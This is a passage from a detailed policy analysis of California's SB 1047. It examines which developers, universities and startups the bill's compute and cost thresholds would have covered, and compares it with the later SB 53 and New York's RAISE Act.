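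| Marin 32B | Stanford | 2025 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.2% | $2.2 million |
| Apertus 70B | ETH Zurich and EPFL | 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3% | $11 million |

So Li was right that academic models were below the threshold, and they were still well below it a year later. No industry model had reached it in 2024 either. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME that "no currently existing system would be classified" under the bill.

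Her forecast about rebalanced investment is harder to dismiss. A university would have needed $175.5 million of computing for one run at the threshold, which a government could afford but no department could. In January 2023, a federal task force that included Li had proposed a national AI research resource costing $2.6 billion over six years. One such run would have taken nearly 7 percent of that. The money was meant for many researchers, so spending that much on a single model would have been odd, but it was possible. The Swiss supercomputer that trained Apertus has more than 10,000 chips comparable to the H100, and it could have passed 10^26 FLOP in about nine months if it had worked on nothing else.

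Li's forecast would have been better supported under the spring versions of the bill. Their similar-performance clause could have covered a training run the size of Apertus by 2027 if efficiency tripled each year, as assumed earlier. The June amendments removed that clause two months before she wrote.

Past growth in computing gives a rough test of Mozilla's "short time." Between BLOOM and Apertus, the largest run in the table grew about sixteenfold in three years, or 2.5-fold a year. Another three years at that pace would bring an academic run to about 10^26 FLOP in 2028. But if the price of computing halved every two years from 2024, that run would cost about $44 million, well under the $100 million floor. On the same assumptions, an academic run would not have met both conditions until about 2030, when it would cost about $135 million. Two models are a thin basis for a trend, and the Government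 Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold in the meantime. In its letter, Mozilla predicted that the threshold would soon be obsolete but did not mention the dollar floor, which is the deciding condition here.

### Was a public university a "person"?

A university that found the money could have had duties under the bill only if it was a "person". Stanford, a private corporation, plainly was one. Berkeley is a campus of a state university, so its status would have depended on how a court read the phrase "any other nongovernmental organization", near the end of the definition of "person" in the California Legislature's enrolled text.

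The word "other" implies that everything listed before it, including corporations and associations, is also nongovernmental. On that reading, the University of California was not a "person" and could have trained a covered model without any duties under the bill. California case law gives this reading some support. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state supreme court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the California False Claims Act, although that law's definition included corporations and organisations. The opening findings of SB 1047 also praise California's "public and private universities", so the drafters had public universities in mind but did not name them in the definition.

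However, the state constitution calls the Regents, who govern the University of California, a corporation, and "corporation" is on the list. The bill also required courts to interpret it liberally. A judge worried about a dangerous model might have been reluctant to excuse its developer just because the state owned the laboratory.

Even if the university itself was exempt, the Attorney General might have argued that its researchers had performed the training and owed the duties personally. A professor is an "individual", and her research group could be a "group of persons acting in concert". This would have been a strange result, because the bill expected a chief technology officer or a more senior "corporate officer" to sign the annual statement, and a research group has neither. A court would more likely have treated the training as the university's work. In a joint project between Berkeley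 and Stanford, the Attorney General could have pursued Stanford instead of the researchers.

None of this would have mattered for training runs of the size universities could afford. It also doesn't help Li's institution, which is private.

### The rule for computing clusters

The bill's separate duty on operators of computing clusters could also have applied to universities, since they run computers as well as train models. A cluster was covered only if its machines had a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, could be used to train AI, and were connected by data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second.

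The earlier figure of about 101,000 H100s assumes 16-bit arithmetic, the usual choice for training in 2024. But the bill did not specify a precision, and an H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At that rate, about 50,500 chips would have been enough. Nvidia's highest advertised figure, which assumes that the chip can skip half of the numbers, would lower the count to about 25,000. Princeton's 300 chips are about 1 percent of even that number, and the Swiss supercomputer would also have fallen short. A state university could have argued that it was not a "person" under this part of the bill either.

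Researchers could still have met the rule as customers of a commercial cluster. If they used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the computing
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- repeat the checks before each further use on that scale
- keep the customer's internet addresses and times of access
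- be able to shut down the resources that the customer was using to train or run models

An operator would have had to keep its records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. The fine for a first violation would have been at most $50,000. The operator could have accepted an institution's contact details in place of an individual's, so a university would not necessarily have had to provide a professor's personal information.

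A group renting 64 chips for a month at 40 percent utilisation would have performed about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what a covered model needed.

### The shutdown requirement

Li and Lofgren both wrote that a "kill switch" would drive people away from open models. Li worried that developers would fear for the programs they had downloaded. Lofgren thought no entrepreneur would build a product on a system whose developer "could pull the plug at any time".

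Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied to Lofgren on August 11 that a developer had to be able to shut down a model only while it possessed the model, and was not responsible for shutting down other people's copies after publishing the weights. Bengio (2024), in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, gave Li the same answer four days later, and added that the exception was there "to make compliance possible for open-source developers".

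They were right about the substance, for the reasons given earlier in the dispute with Andreessen Horowitz. Wiener's only overstatement was telling Lofgren that "the bill is clear" on this, which was not true until the August amendments. Under either version of the bill, a student with a downloaded copy of a model could have kept using it after the original developer shut down its own copies.

Lofgren's point applies better to a model that stays on the developer's servers, because a startup or research group that pays for access can lose it suddenly. But the developer can withdraw such a model whether or not the law requires a shutdown capability, so SB 1047 would have added little to that risk.

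### Would developers have stopped publishing weights?

In his letter to Lofgren, Wiener mentioned several amendments made for the open-source community and repeated that the bill covered only the most expensive models. He did not answer her main argument, which was about liability. His points show which companies had duties under the bill, but not how those companies would have responded to them.

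The argument is that a developer would be responsible for derivatives of its model, which it could not monitor or recall once the weights were public. If a disaster followed, a court would decide whether the developer's precautions had been reasonable. A company that kept its model on its own servers could more easily show that they were. Some companies would therefore stop publishing their best models, and the universities and startups that rely on such models would have to work without them.

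Li and Lofgren overstated the liability by writing as if the original developer would answer for any misuse of its model. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, whose signatories included Stuart Russell and Bin Yu of Berkeley, lists four conditions that all had to be met before a developer paid damages under the final text: the harm was catastrophic, the model exceeded both thresholds, a search engine or a weaker model could not have enabled the harm just as well, and the developer had failed to take reasonable care. Using an open model to write spam would therefore not have exposed its developer to a claim under SB 1047.

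The same letter argues that liability could stop a release only if the developer believed that the risk of catastrophe was too high. This seems wrong to the extent that courts are unpredictable. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote that a developer might release a model after taking what it sincerely thought were reasonable precautions, and a jury might disagree years later, when opinions about AI had changed. A developer that feared this could decide not to release a model it thought was safe.

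The enrolled bill reduced that uncertainty somewhat. In judging reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of other developers with similarly powerful models. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive". Li and Lofgren were writing about the July text, which required "reasonable assurance", a standard that Mozilla called open-ended.

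Supporters did not really deny that the bill might stop some releases. Bengio wrote that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would "not be a trivial box-checking exercise". The academics who signed the supporting letter accepted that developers might "think more carefully about releasing models", and thought this would be no bad thing. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener believed the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening the open ecosystem. The two sides disagreed mainly about which open releases the bill would discourage. Supporters expected to lose only models too dangerous to publish, while opponents expected companies to hold back safe ones as well.

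#### What researchers and startups stood to lose

*Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, from a group of opponents that included the R Street Institute, acknowledged that the bill banned no existing open model but called it a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open AI near the frontier. Training Llama 3.1 405B had taken 38 percent of the threshold compute, so Meta could have published a model trained with two and a half times as much compute and still had no duties under the bill.

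Small research groups could not have made full use of larger models. At 16-bit precision, the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 gigabytes, while a server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. A group with one such server would have to compress the model or choose a smaller one. Large laboratories could also have kept publishing small models, including new ones trained on the output of a covered model. These new models would not have counted as derivatives because they aren't copies.

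The loss would have been greater for people who need the strongest model available. The coalition pointed to safety research, especially work on what happens inside a model, which usually requires the weights. If a dangerous behaviour appeared only in covered models, and all of those were closed, academics would have needed a company's permission to study it.

Cole Roberts, chief executive of the healthcare startup Tulip Trials, commented on the *Open Letter* that his company could not do its work without open-source AI. Brooks (2024), writing as head of public policy at the model developer Stability AI, warned in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* that the bill might suppress open releases and cripple "a wider ecosystem" of independent researchers and small businesses. If it had suppressed open releases, a startup like Roberts's could have kept every model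 it had already downloaded, but competitors that could afford closed models would have had better ones each year, and the startup would eventually have had to pay for access too.

#### The evidence either way

Meta's decision mattered most because its Llama models were the leading American open-weight models. In June 2024 its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener in a letter that the bill would discourage open-weight releases, Local News Matters reported. The letter is direct testimony from a developer the bill would likely have covered, but Meta was trying to stop the bill and had good reason to make the threat sound serious.

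Lofgren cited as a precedent Meta's recent decision not to release advanced multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, in the European Union because of EU rules. The decision shows that Meta will hold back a model over regulation, but it is less clear whether Meta would have done the same in response to California's bill. Once weights are public, people can copy them anywhere, and Wiener wrote in his letter that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state. Meta would therefore have had to choose between publishing a covered model to everyone and publishing it to no one, and withholding it from everyone would have meant giving up much more than skipping one market.

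Stoica predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which ranked above every American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard Stoica had helped to create. Because this happened without the law, the rise of Chinese open models can't count as evidence for what SB 1047 would have done, though it doesn't prove Stoica wrong about the law's effect either.

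Supporters had no example of a company that had published a very large model under a similar duty of care. They could point to the bill's text, which covered no 2024 model and did not forbid open release, and to the voluntary safety commitments that large developers had already made. Those commitments suggest that developers would have done some of the testing without the bill, but they provide little evidence about liability, which was what worried open developers.

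The indirect argument is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is the only argument in Li's article that applied to academics as they were in 2024. The bill could well have led a company like Meta to keep some later models closed. But "cripple" and "death knell" would be accurate only if the bill had closed nearly every model universities use, including models far too small to be covered.

### What CalCompute offered

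SB 1047 also promised researchers a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which even firm opponents of the bill liked. House Science Committee Democrats published a letter in which Lofgren supported CalCompute but asked the legislature to put the bill aside. Mozilla also applauded the idea. Li did not mention it, although she wanted more public investment in academic AI.

The Senate Judiciary Committee had described the March version as calling for creating the cluster, but the enrolled text, in the California Legislature's records, called only for a plan. A consortium of 14 members, drawn from universities, national laboratories, labour organisations, public-interest groups and others, was to design a "framework" for CalCompute, which the Government Operations Agency was to send to the legislature by January 1, 2026. The framework had to estimate the cost, suggest sources of funding and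 propose how to decide which users and projects would get computing time.

The bill described the cluster as a cloud platform that its operator fully owned and hosted, with staff to run it and help people use it. The consortium had to try to place it within the University of California, which could accept private donations for it. But the bill didn't specify a number of chips or a budget, and even the planning could start only after the legislature had set money aside for it in a budget act.

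Eight groups opposed to the bill complained on August 27, in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), that CalCompute had become "a mere feasibility study" and might never be created. That was a fair description of the final text, but an odd complaint from groups that wanted a veto, which would end the study as well.

A shared cluster could have given academics much more computing power without bringing them under the bill. Renting a thousand H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour each cost about $22 million. Split among fifty research groups, the cluster would give each group the equivalent of twenty chips all year, several times what a typical academic in the Brown survey could use. Even if the whole cluster trained a single model without interruption, it would take eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

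At ten times that size, CalCompute could have produced a covered model in under ten months, and the bill itself would have met Li's condition about rebalanced investment. That would have required a budget of about $220 million a year, which nobody had proposed. After the veto, Wiener's 2025 successor bill, SB 53, again included a consortium to plan a public cluster, which the California Assembly's analysis described as supporting AI research and safety testing.

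## September 2024 to December 2026: the veto, later laws and how the thresholds would have aged

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. If he had signed it, its compute thresholds would have stayed the same until at least 2027, when the Government Operations Agency could first have changed them. The models that companies trained over that period, and the price of computing, are therefore a fair test of the forecasts people made about the bill in the summer of 2024.

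### The veto message

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill for "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models". He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. His objection was close to the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that the bill would cover too many developers. He did not mention startups or claim that the bill covered small companies.

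He also questioned whether regulation should be based on a model's cost and the number of computations used to develop it, rather than on an evaluation of the system's actual risks. He faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

Small developers had reason to be wary of that alternative. A five-person company that sold hospitals a triage tool built on someone else's model would have had no developer duties under SB 1047, however risky the tool was, but might well have had some under a rule based on use. Newsom proposed no specific rule, so it is hard to know whether he would have exempted such a company. A test of actual risk would also have been hard to apply before training, when SB 1047's first duties would have begun, because a developer knows its computing budget at that point but can't yet test what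 the model can do.

Newsom also complained that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. That was true only for the system's developer, whose duties did not depend on how customers used the system.

Some later accounts of the veto reintroduced the claim that the bill covered startups. The law firm Mintz (2025) wrote that Newsom had vetoed the bill over concerns that included "coverage of startups for liability". It also attributed to him a remark about burdens on the state's leading AI companies, but that remark is not in the veto message and would not have concerned small firms.

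*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that Newsom did call the bill too broad. He proposed a task force led by Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who had warned that the bill would cripple academic research. Li's startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. If it had divided the money as the startup in the earlier example did, its largest training run would have cost about $54 million, less than a third of the price of 10^26 FLOP.

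### Which models have passed 10^26 FLOP

Most large developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders can't list every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The best public source is Epoch AI, which estimates training compute from published details, information about a company's hardware, or benchmark scores. Three models are above the threshold in its published estimates. The costs below use the earlier rate of $2.50 per H100-hour.

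| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated FLOP | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | $807 million |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | $263 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | $878 million |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is the weakest. Epoch AI labels it speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may not have reached the threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may have been wrongly left out. Its estimate is 6.4 × 10^25, but estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could mean that the model used 1.4 × 10^26.

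Several other models have no published compute estimate. In its mid-2025 table, Epoch AI judged only that OpenAI's o1, o3, GPT-4.1 and Sora and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2 and Veo 3 had probably used more than 10^25 FLOP. Any of them might have passed 10^26.

A more recent Epoch AI summary, which links to polling data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since Grok 4, so the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations is probably well above three. SB 1047 would have made them easier to count, because every developer of a covered model would have had to publish a redacted safety protocol.

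By contrast, when Brookings explained SB 53, a later California law that also uses 10^26 FLOP, it stated that no current model met the threshold, which it called "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 had already been trained with more than four times that much compute. WilmerHale was more careful, writing in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) that few companies had publicly disclosed passing the threshold and that it expected more to do so within a year.

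### The forecast about startups

In August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz predicted that SB 1047's thresholds would soon cover "a large number of startups". It based this prediction on Moore's Law and the growth of training compute.

The firm was right about the growth, which it had put at 4.1-fold a year. The largest known training run went from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023, to about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 nineteen months later. A tenfold increase over that period works out to:

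10^(12/19) ≈ 4.3-fold a year

The firm also expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year. It had started from the wrong count, as explained earlier, but its prediction holds up fairly well for models of at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the size it was actually counting. It had found at least three of these, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 table has twelve. Several of the twelve, including GPT-4o, were already out when the firm wrote, so the growth over that year was smaller than the two numbers suggest. (GPT-4, which the firm had counted as a probable case, is not among them, because its estimate is now 2.1 × 10^25.)

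Those twelve models came from six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. The full table goes down to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold for initial training, and still includes only twelve developers. The number of large models could therefore have grown every year without a startup getting any closer to being covered.

Epoch AI's projections of future models have the same limitation, because they count models and one company may train many of them. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central estimate of about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with a range of about 10 to 80 for 2027.

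The projections also leave out cost, which would have mattered more each year under SB 1047. If the price of an operation halved every two years from 2024, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $22 million in 2030. With 3 percent inflation, the bill's $100 million floor would have risen to about $116 million by then. A developer would have needed about 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP to be covered, and many of the projected 200 models would presumably have used less.

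The firm's Moore's Law argument was therefore wrong about startups that train their own models. Cheaper computing would have let them do more training for the same money, but it would not have lowered the bill's $100 million threshold.

Startups needed much more funding to be covered in larger numbers, and some got it. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Reflection AI raised $2 billion that October. With the same split as in the earlier example, either could have afforded a training run of about $467 million, or 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 2024 prices. Both companies could plausibly have been covered, although neither developed any of the three models estimated to be above the threshold.

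Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in xAI, whose Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP. So the firm was right that the bill could reach startups in its portfolio. But a company that could pay for about $800 million of computing is not representative of the "large number" in the firm's forecast.

Developers have also spent heavily on compute that SB 1047 would probably not have counted. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies using much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods. It adds that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. An article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in March 2026 found that final training runs account for a minority of companies' research and development spending on compute.

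### Does 10^26 FLOP still cost $100 million?

In 2024 the compute threshold was harder to meet than the cost threshold. Whether that was still true in 2026 depends on which chip a developer used to calculate the cost of the training run.

Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, has a peak of about 2,250 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, the earlier formula gives:

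10^26 / (2,250 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 30.9 million chip-hours

The H100 needs 70.2 million GPU-hours. Rental prices vary a lot between providers and contracts, so the table assumes a range of prices for 2026. It compares each cost with a threshold of $103 million, the original $100 million after one adjustment for 3 percent inflation.

| Chip | Rent per hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Harder threshold to meet |
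|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.50 | $176 million | Compute |
| H100 | $2.00 | $140 million | Compute |
| H100 | $1.40 | $98 million | Cost |
| B200 | $5.00 | $154 million | Compute |
| B200 | $4.00 | $123 million | Compute |
| B200 | $3.00 | $93 million | Cost |

The break-even rents, at which 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, are about $1.47 an hour for an H100 and $3.34 for a B200. At $2 for an H100 or $4 for a B200, which seem reasonable middle values, 10^26 FLOP still costs more than $100 million, so the compute threshold still determines who is covered. But the margin is much smaller than it was in 2024, and a developer renting B200s on a cheap long contract might already pay less than $100 million for that much compute.

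The bill's vague rule on average market prices could therefore have mattered in 2026. Suppose an H100 rented for $2 an hour and a B200 for $3. A company training on B200s would have wanted to use the B200 price, because 10^26 FLOP then fell below the cost floor, while the Attorney General might have argued for an average that included older chips. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have avoided this dispute, because it cost more than $103 million at either price. The dispute would therefore have affected only companies able to spend more than $90 million, on runs just above the compute threshold.

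Little had changed for fine-tuning by 2026. Even on B200s at $3 an hour, reaching the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP cost about $28 million, almost three times the $10 million floor. A startup that spent $12 million on fine-tuning would still have fallen short of the compute threshold and had no duties.

### DeepSeek's cheap models

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, showed how capable a model could be without coming near either threshold. A month later, the company released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through problems step by step.

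DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the rule of thumb gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 percent of the compute set as SB 1047's threshold, and its reported cost of $5.6 million was less than 6 percent of the bill's $100 million cost threshold. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000, which brings the total for both stages to about $5.9 million.

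The earlier caveats about the V3 figure apply to both. Because they leave out research and experiments, they greatly understate what it cost to become a company that could train V3, and a startup with $6 million could not simply have done the same. These omissions matter much less for coverage under SB 1047, because the bill counted only the computing used to train the model. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, V3 would have stayed below both thresholds.

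DeepSeek did not pay an unusually low price for each operation. Scaling its reported cost up to SB 1047's threshold gives:

$5.6 million × 10^26 / (3.3 × 10^24) ≈ $170 million

This is close to the $175.5 million used for H100s throughout. V3 was cheap because it needed so little compute to perform well, and that kind of efficiency would have made the spring 2024 versions of the bill risky for small developers. V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o on many benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. No one can check whether V3 matched what 10^26 FLOP could have achieved in 2024, because no known model released that year was that large. But under the spring versions, a company like DeepSeek would have had to consider whether its model did, and the June amendments removed that need.

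DeepSeek's success supports Newsom's objection that a bill aimed at the largest models could miss capable smaller ones. It also counts against the claim that SB 1047 would have covered efficient startups, because the final text would not have covered its V3 and R1 models.

### SB 53 and its revenue test

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It took effect on January 1, 2026, apart from some later provisions, according to the National Law Review. Despite Newsom's earlier doubts about thresholds based on compute, SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It has no minimum training cost, and the number of duties a developer has depends on its revenue.

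Until July 2025, the bill applied to any developer above the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then proposed adding a minimum annual revenue of $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". A startup with less revenue would have had none of a large developer's duties, however big its model.

By September the revenue threshold was $500 million, but a lighter set of duties now applied to every developer above the compute threshold. The September text was therefore stricter than the July proposal for a heavily funded startup with no sales, but more lenient for a company with $300 million in revenue. WilmerHale points out that affiliates' revenue also counts, so a ten-person laboratory owned by Google would not get the lighter treatment.

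The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) sets out both groups of duties. A developer that meets only the compute test must:

- publish a short report with each new model, covering basics such as its release date, intended uses and the languages it supports
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
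- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk
- respect the law's protections for whistleblowers

A developer that also has more than $500 million in revenue must write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and give employees an anonymous way to report concerns. The committee describes the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation as applying only to these larger developers. A startup above the compute threshold would probably spend very little on the lighter duties, since most developers already publish this sort of information when they release a model.

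#### How SB 53 counts fine-tuning

SB 53 has no separate trigger for fine-tuning. A model's compute includes its original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. JD Supra's *California SB 53* therefore advises companies to estimate the cumulative compute of every model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified".

That advice could alarm a startup that, on the natural reading of the law, isn't a frontier developer. If the startup spent $5,000 fine-tuning an open-weight model that another company had trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the cumulative total would be above the threshold. But the law's definition refers to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the startup itself used only a tiny fraction of 10^26 FLOP.

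The next table compares the two bills for some of the cases that caused trouble earlier.

| What the developer does | SB 1047 as enrolled | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No duties | No duties |
| Trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP for $193 million, with no revenue | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| Spends $60 million fine-tuning another company's covered model | Full duties | No duties |
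| Trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 6 × 10^25 a year later | Unclear | Covered; duties depend on revenue |

SB 53 clearly places a lighter burden on small firms in the second and third cases. In the last case, it removes the uncertainty about whether to add separate stages of training together, but the developer is covered as a result.

SB 53 could eventually cover some firms training their own models that SB 1047 would have left out, because SB 53 sets no minimum training cost. If 10^26 FLOP costs $22 million in 2030, a startup that spends that much on training will have SB 53's lighter duties. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The bill's July version would have let the Attorney General change the definition, but not extend it to less well-resourced developers without a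 new law. Andreessen Horowitz had wanted a similar protection in SB 1047.

The revenue test also does not protect large universities. Stanford takes in far more than $500 million a year, so if it trained a model above the compute threshold and counted as a developer, it would face the full duties, while a richer startup with no sales would face only the lighter ones. This was still a remote possibility in 2026, and the University of California supported the bill despite it.

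#### The startup claim in reverse

The best-known objection to SB 53's coverage was that it left out small developers. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to a focus on large developers "to the exclusion of other developers". They named DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build a powerful and potentially risky model. They also cited the expert group Newsom set up after the veto, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

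The three groups wrongly wrote that SB 53 applied to models above 10^26 FLOP only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. Developers with less revenue had lighter duties under the law. DeepSeek was also a poor example of what the revenue test would miss, because V3 used about 3 percent of the threshold compute and would not have been covered even without the test. To cover V3, the groups would have needed to ask for a much lower compute threshold, which would also have covered more small companies.

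Supporters and neutral observers also overlooked the lighter duties. In a letter backing the bill, Anthropic praised its "exemptions for smaller companies". Mintz contrasted SB 1047 with the new law, which it said exempted smaller startups. A startup is exempt from every duty only if it stays below the compute threshold, as nearly all do.

After SB 53 was signed, Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, made a milder version of the firm's argument against SB 1047. He acknowledged that SB 53 had thoughtful provisions for startups, but warned that regulating how companies develop AI risked squeezing startups out. The law's definitions can neither confirm nor refute this prediction. It is harder to believe than the equivalent warning about SB 1047, because SB 53 does not require developers to undergo audits, be able to shut a model down, or withhold a dangerous one.

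### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its coverage rules resembled SB 1047's. The act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It applied only to developers that had trained such a model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models.

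The act had an extra rule for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Many startups can afford that, but one that spent $6 million on distillation would still have been far below the $100 million total that made a company a large developer.

The 2025 text also exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were engaged in academic research. Stanford and Berkeley would therefore not have needed to argue about the meaning of "person", a question that SB 1047 left to the courts.

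Even so, Jack Clark of Anthropic, which later supported SB 53, raised the worry about small companies again, writing that large fines for minor technical violations could be a real risk to smaller companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the fines at up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency requirements and $30 million for later ones. But a company could face them as a large developer only after spending more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the act, replied that he had designed it not to apply to small companies. The text supports him if "small" refers to spending, but a company of ten people could still have been covered, as under SB 1047.

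Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments, completed in March 2026, made it much more like SB 53. For the main duties, they replaced the $100 million spending test with a test of whether annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They also cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same date California's agency could have begun changing SB 1047's compute thresholds.
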